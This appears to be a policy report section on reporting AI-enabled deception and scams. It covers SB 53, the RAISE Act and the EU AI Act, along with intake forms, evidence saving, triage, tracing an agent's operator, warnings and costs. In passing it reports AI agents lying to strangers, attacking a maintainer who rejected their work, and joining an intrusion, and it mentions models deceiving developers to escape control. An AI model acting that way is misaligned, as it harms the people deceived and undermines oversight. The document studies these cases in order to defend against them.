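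The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to accept reports from the public as well as from developers, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a working portal for both. Under the bill, the office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

The form must include questions about why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. An outsider will seldom know either. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the exception is a model that deceives its own developer to escape control. The agent on GitHub lied to strangers and injured nobody, so a report from Demir probably wouldn't have counted.

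New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its reporting rules, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), closely follow California's and also make review of public reports optional. But developers have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. Under both laws, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

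| Rule | Who must report, and when | What an outsider can do | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The provider, within 2 to 15 days, though probably with little effect before December 2027 | Complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act | The reporting rule requires no publication |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | The provider, without undue delay | Make a formal complaint under this part only if they build products on the model | The reporting rule requires no publication |
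| California, SB 53 | The developer, within 15 days | Report through the state portal | A yearly anonymised summary from January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer, within 72 hours from January 2027 | Report to a new state office | A yearly anonymised summary from January 2028 |

California and New York both exempt the reports from public-records laws. The yearly summaries will cover only incidents that officials have reviewed, so reports from the public that officials never review won't be counted. Individuals can't sue a developer for failing to report an incident. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's law creates no right to sue.

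More changes are likely. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with rules on reporting frontier AI incidents. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws altogether.

Companies' own reporting forms also matter because people usually complain to the business they dealt with. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. When Wei and Heim wrote in 2025, some AI developers had no form for reporting harm, and some forms didn't ask what the harm was. SB 53 now requires developers to publish a way to contact them when they release a new frontier model, but doesn't require them to reply.

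### Taking in a report

A reporting channel for AI-enabled deception should not ask people to prove, or even believe, that AI was involved. Demir spotted malware but mistook the agent for a human, and scam victims often can't tell whether software wrote the messages. The form could ask what happened, what seemed wrong, how the person checked, and whether money or anything else is still at risk, with an optional question about AI at the end. Investigators can decide later whether to include the case in AI statistics.

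The best place for the form is inside the app where the deception happened. The poll on faulty products supports this only by analogy, but the FTC received more fraud reports after simplifying its website, which is direct evidence that convenience matters. People who come across a deception but have no account with the app, or don't know which company is responsible, also need a way to report it.

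A single public desk could serve both targets and bystanders. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and its staff pass each report to the right agency. Wei and Heim describe it as a way to keep reporting simple. For online fraud, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and Britain's Action Fraud have played a similar role. A desk for AI-enabled deception would also need to accept cases that may not be crimes, and it would often have to pass them to a private company.

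The desk should know who the reporter is but not reveal that person's identity to the people it investigates. Anonymous reports are harder to follow up, and an investigator may need to ask Ruth for her grandson's real number. Some people won't report without anonymity, especially insiders in criminal groups, so the desk should accept anonymous reports too and give those senders a way to receive questions.

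### Saving the evidence

Evidence can disappear before anyone reads the report, because the operator may delete the account or the platform may remove it along with its contents. The platform should therefore save a copy of the reported messages, original files, account identifiers, timestamps, and any links or payment details as soon as a report arrives.

The platform should copy the reported content from its own systems where it can. A screenshot that the reporter uploads is weaker evidence, since people have apparently used AI-generated screenshots to support false complaints about Chinese dissidents. If encryption prevents the platform from reading a conversation, the recipient's phone can send the relevant messages with the report.

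The original audio or image may also contain a machine-readable mark showing that AI made it. The AI Act now requires providers to add such marks, and systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Recording the voice note with a second phone might remove the mark. A missing mark doesn't prove that a voice is real, because criminals can use tools that don't add one.

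Wei and Heim note that companies worried about lawsuits sometimes deliberately keep fewer records. The EU's amended AI Act partly addresses this problem by letting the AI Office order companies it directly supervises to retain data and documents. The office can do this only to check whether they comply with the Act, so the power won't help with most frauds.

Saving messages affects people who never agreed to it, including a reported person who turns out to be innocent. The saved copy should include only messages from the reported account and the reporter, and the platform should delete it after a fixed period unless it opens a case.

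### Grouping and triage

Suppose the account that wrote to Ruth also wrote to 399 other people. At the illustrative rates from the simple model of discovery, 5% notice the deception and 5% of those report it, so the 400 people would send one report on average. The chance of at least one report is about 63%, but the chance of two or more is only 26%. A desk that compares reports only with each other will therefore often have no second report to compare with the first.

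The reporting desk should search the platform's records for related messages. In the company phishing trial, staff could have traced each report of a real attack to about 31 similar emails. A search for similar wording would miss stories that a language model wrote separately, so the desk should look for details that are harder to vary, such as a bank account, phone number, web address, device or voice file. An operator can change these too, but opening new bank accounts takes more work than generating new text.

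The desk also has to decide what to handle first. It should consider whether anyone can still prevent the harm, whether the reporter has checked through a separate channel, and whether the platform's records fit the report. It can't rely on the number of reports, because a tailored scam may produce only one and an attacker can produce thousands.

The evidence needed to act should depend on how much damage a mistake would do. Meta banned advertisers only if its software calculated at least a 95% probability of fraud, but steps milder than a ban could require less evidence.

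| What the desk has | What it can do |
|---|---|
| A suspicion that nobody has checked | Save the evidence and search for matches |
| A suspicion that the reporter has checked independently | Stop the account from messaging strangers for a day, and alert the bank |
| Platform records that support the report | Suspend the account and warn the others it contacted |
| Links to other accounts, or signs of an AI agent | Send the case to model providers and an authority |

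The argument for relying on checked suspicions is based on calculations from laboratory results, which suggest that unchecked suspicions are nearly always wrong when fakes are rare. The table is an untested proposal. Platforms could run a trial with their existing records to measure how often the temporary limits affect innocent accounts.

### Passing the case on

The organisation that receives a report should remain responsible for the whole case, under one reference number, until another organisation formally accepts it. Otherwise the platform, the bank and the model provider can each reasonably decide that the case is another organisation's problem, as Giles found when he tried to report Katie Jones.

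Recipients need different information. The bank needs the account number and payment time but not Ruth's messages to her family, and the voice company needs the recording but not her bank details. A short standard form would make it easier to send each recipient what it needs. Wei and Heim cite American cybersecurity as a warning, because 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other.

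A tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to the scam network in Cambodia, so sharing between companies can work. But banks and phone companies in the FTC's advisory group couldn't agree on what they could share about scam texts. Wei and Heim found that people and companies in other industries often cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting. A law could specify which details companies may share about a suspected deception and protect companies that share them in good faith.

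Pesticide reporting offers a model for deciding which reports to pass to higher levels. It links local, state and national systems, and Wei and Heim explain that such arrangements let lower levels pass on only what is useful more widely. A national authority doesn't need a report of every scam call that imitates a grandson, but it would want to know if the same voice company appeared in 300 cases.

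### Finding an agent's operator

A target can see an agent's account but not who runs the agent. Only the provider of the underlying model can match a message to a customer, and the platform may not know which provider to ask. The platform could send several providers a few of the agent's messages with exact times, and each provider could search its logs for a match.

A provider should confirm a match without naming the customer, and disclose the customer's identity only to an authority with the legal power to demand it. Otherwise anyone could learn a stranger's identity by reporting them as a bot. In urgent cases the provider can stop the agent while the authority prepares its request.

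The customer may not know what the agent has done. AISI's staff didn't realise that their agent was arguing with a student, and OpenAI helped to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion before recognising that its own agents were involved. The provider's first message should therefore ask the customer to stop the agent and keep its logs, without accusing them of fraud. If the logs show that the agent acted against its instructions, the case should also go into the reporting system for developers.

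This search fails if the operator runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Investigators can still trace the server, the phone number or the money, much as they would with a human scammer. Platforms could also require a named contact for every account that an agent runs. Probably only honest operators would comply, but the rule would still cover cases like AISI's, in which nobody intended any deception.

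### Replying, and warning others

People who file a report should get an immediate acknowledgement, a result when there is one, and a way to object if the desk rejects their report. SB 53 entitles insiders to monthly updates on reports they make to large developers, but it doesn't entitle members of the public to them. Some railway companies left their confidential reporting system because they thought it achieved nothing. The railway example is only an analogy, but the phishing trial suggests that feedback encourages people to report again.

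Scammers can fake a reply too, as they already do when they pose as FTC officials. The desk should put its answer where the person filed the report and never ask for money or passwords. Anyone who gets an unexpected call about their case should be able to hang up and check the app for the same message.

Warning the other people a reported account has messaged may prevent more harm than removing the account. Most of the people the FBI contacted during cryptocurrency scams did not know they were being scammed. A platform has the list of recipients and could warn all of them within minutes.

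A warning can damage an innocent person's reputation, so a platform should check its records before issuing one and claim no more than it knows. "We could not confirm who runs this account, and it has asked several people for money" is more defensible than "this is a criminal". Policy Options was similarly careful in what it wrote about Daniel Robson. Editors who caught Margaux Blanchard could have sent one another a similar warning.

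### One report, start to finish

Ruth has already set up the $2,000 payment when her daughter reaches the real grandson at 5:40 p.m. Ruth presses "report" in the messaging app, answers four questions, and writes that her grandson is at work and never sent the message. She leaves the question about AI blank.

The app sends the platform the voice note, the messages and the payment details. A program moves the report to the front of the queue because the person reporting has checked the claim and the money may not have left yet. At 5:48 the platform stops the reported account from messaging strangers and gives the bank the number of the account due to receive the money. The bank holds Ruth's payment and looks into that account.

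Nobody else has reported the fake grandson, but a staff member searches for the bank account and finds it in a week-old report about a flat that didn't exist. The stories are otherwise different, but the accounts that sent the messages used the same device, which gives the platform enough evidence to suspend them and look for others. It finds six accounts, and at 6:30 it warns everyone they have written to. Eleven people reply that they were about to pay.

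The accounts answered most messages within three seconds, day and night, which suggests an AI agent ran them. The platform sends samples to several model providers, and one finds a customer whose agent wrote them. The voice company finds the recording that somebody uploaded to make the voice note. Both companies cut off the customer's access and keep their records for the police.

Two days later, Ruth reads in the app that the bank stopped the payment, the platform closed six accounts, and the police have the case. They haven't found the operator, who paid both companies with stolen cards.

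All of these actions are technically possible today, but they depend on companies reading reports promptly and sharing what they find. If the platform had ignored the report, as Meta's staff estimated Meta did with most valid ones, Ruth would still have saved her $2,000 by cancelling the payment herself, but the eleven other people might have lost their money.

### Floods, false reports, retaliation and cost

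Anyone can use AI to write thousands of plausible reports, either to get an opponent banned or to bury a true report among false ones. Limiting how many reports one account can file helps a little, but a determined attacker has many accounts. Ranking cases by evidence from the platform's own records works better, because an attacker can't easily add a payment request to someone else's message history.

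Mass reporting can also be evidence of a coordinated campaign. If 3,000 new accounts report the same dissident in one afternoon, the desk should investigate those accounts before it takes any action against the dissident.

Some false reports will get through. When the desk restricts an account, it should tell the owner why, unless doing so would endanger the reporter or an investigation. The owner should also be able to appeal to a person who didn't make the original decision. Temporary restrictions should expire automatically, and the desk should renew them only on new evidence. Otherwise an attacker could keep a small business offline for weeks by filing the same complaint every day.

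Confidentiality protects reporters poorly when the deception had a small audience. An operator who wrote to three people can guess who complained. Wei and Heim point out that people fear retaliation even in anonymous systems. The agent that attacked Shambaugh could identify him without guessing because he had rejected its work in public. To make a reporter harder to identify, the desk could wait until it has evidence against other accounts and close them all together, but more people may send money while it waits. If people are already sending money, the desk should probably act at once and warn the reporter about the risk of retaliation.

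A large company could afford this, though the cost would be considerable. Meta's staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports of scam messages a week. If only one report in five were valid, there would be 500,000 reports a week, and spending five minutes on each would take about 1,200 full-time staff. At $100,000 per person, that would cost $120 million a year, less than 1% of the $16 billion that Meta once projected it would earn from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta disputes that projection, but even a tenth of it would be more than ten times the cost. Software would also do much of the sorting, as it did at the company in the phishing trial.

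Smaller platforms and volunteers who maintain free software can't afford this, so they will need a shared desk that somebody else pays for. Governments could fund it themselves or charge the largest platforms and model providers. If those companies pay for the desk, they shouldn't choose its staff, because some of its cases will be about their own products.
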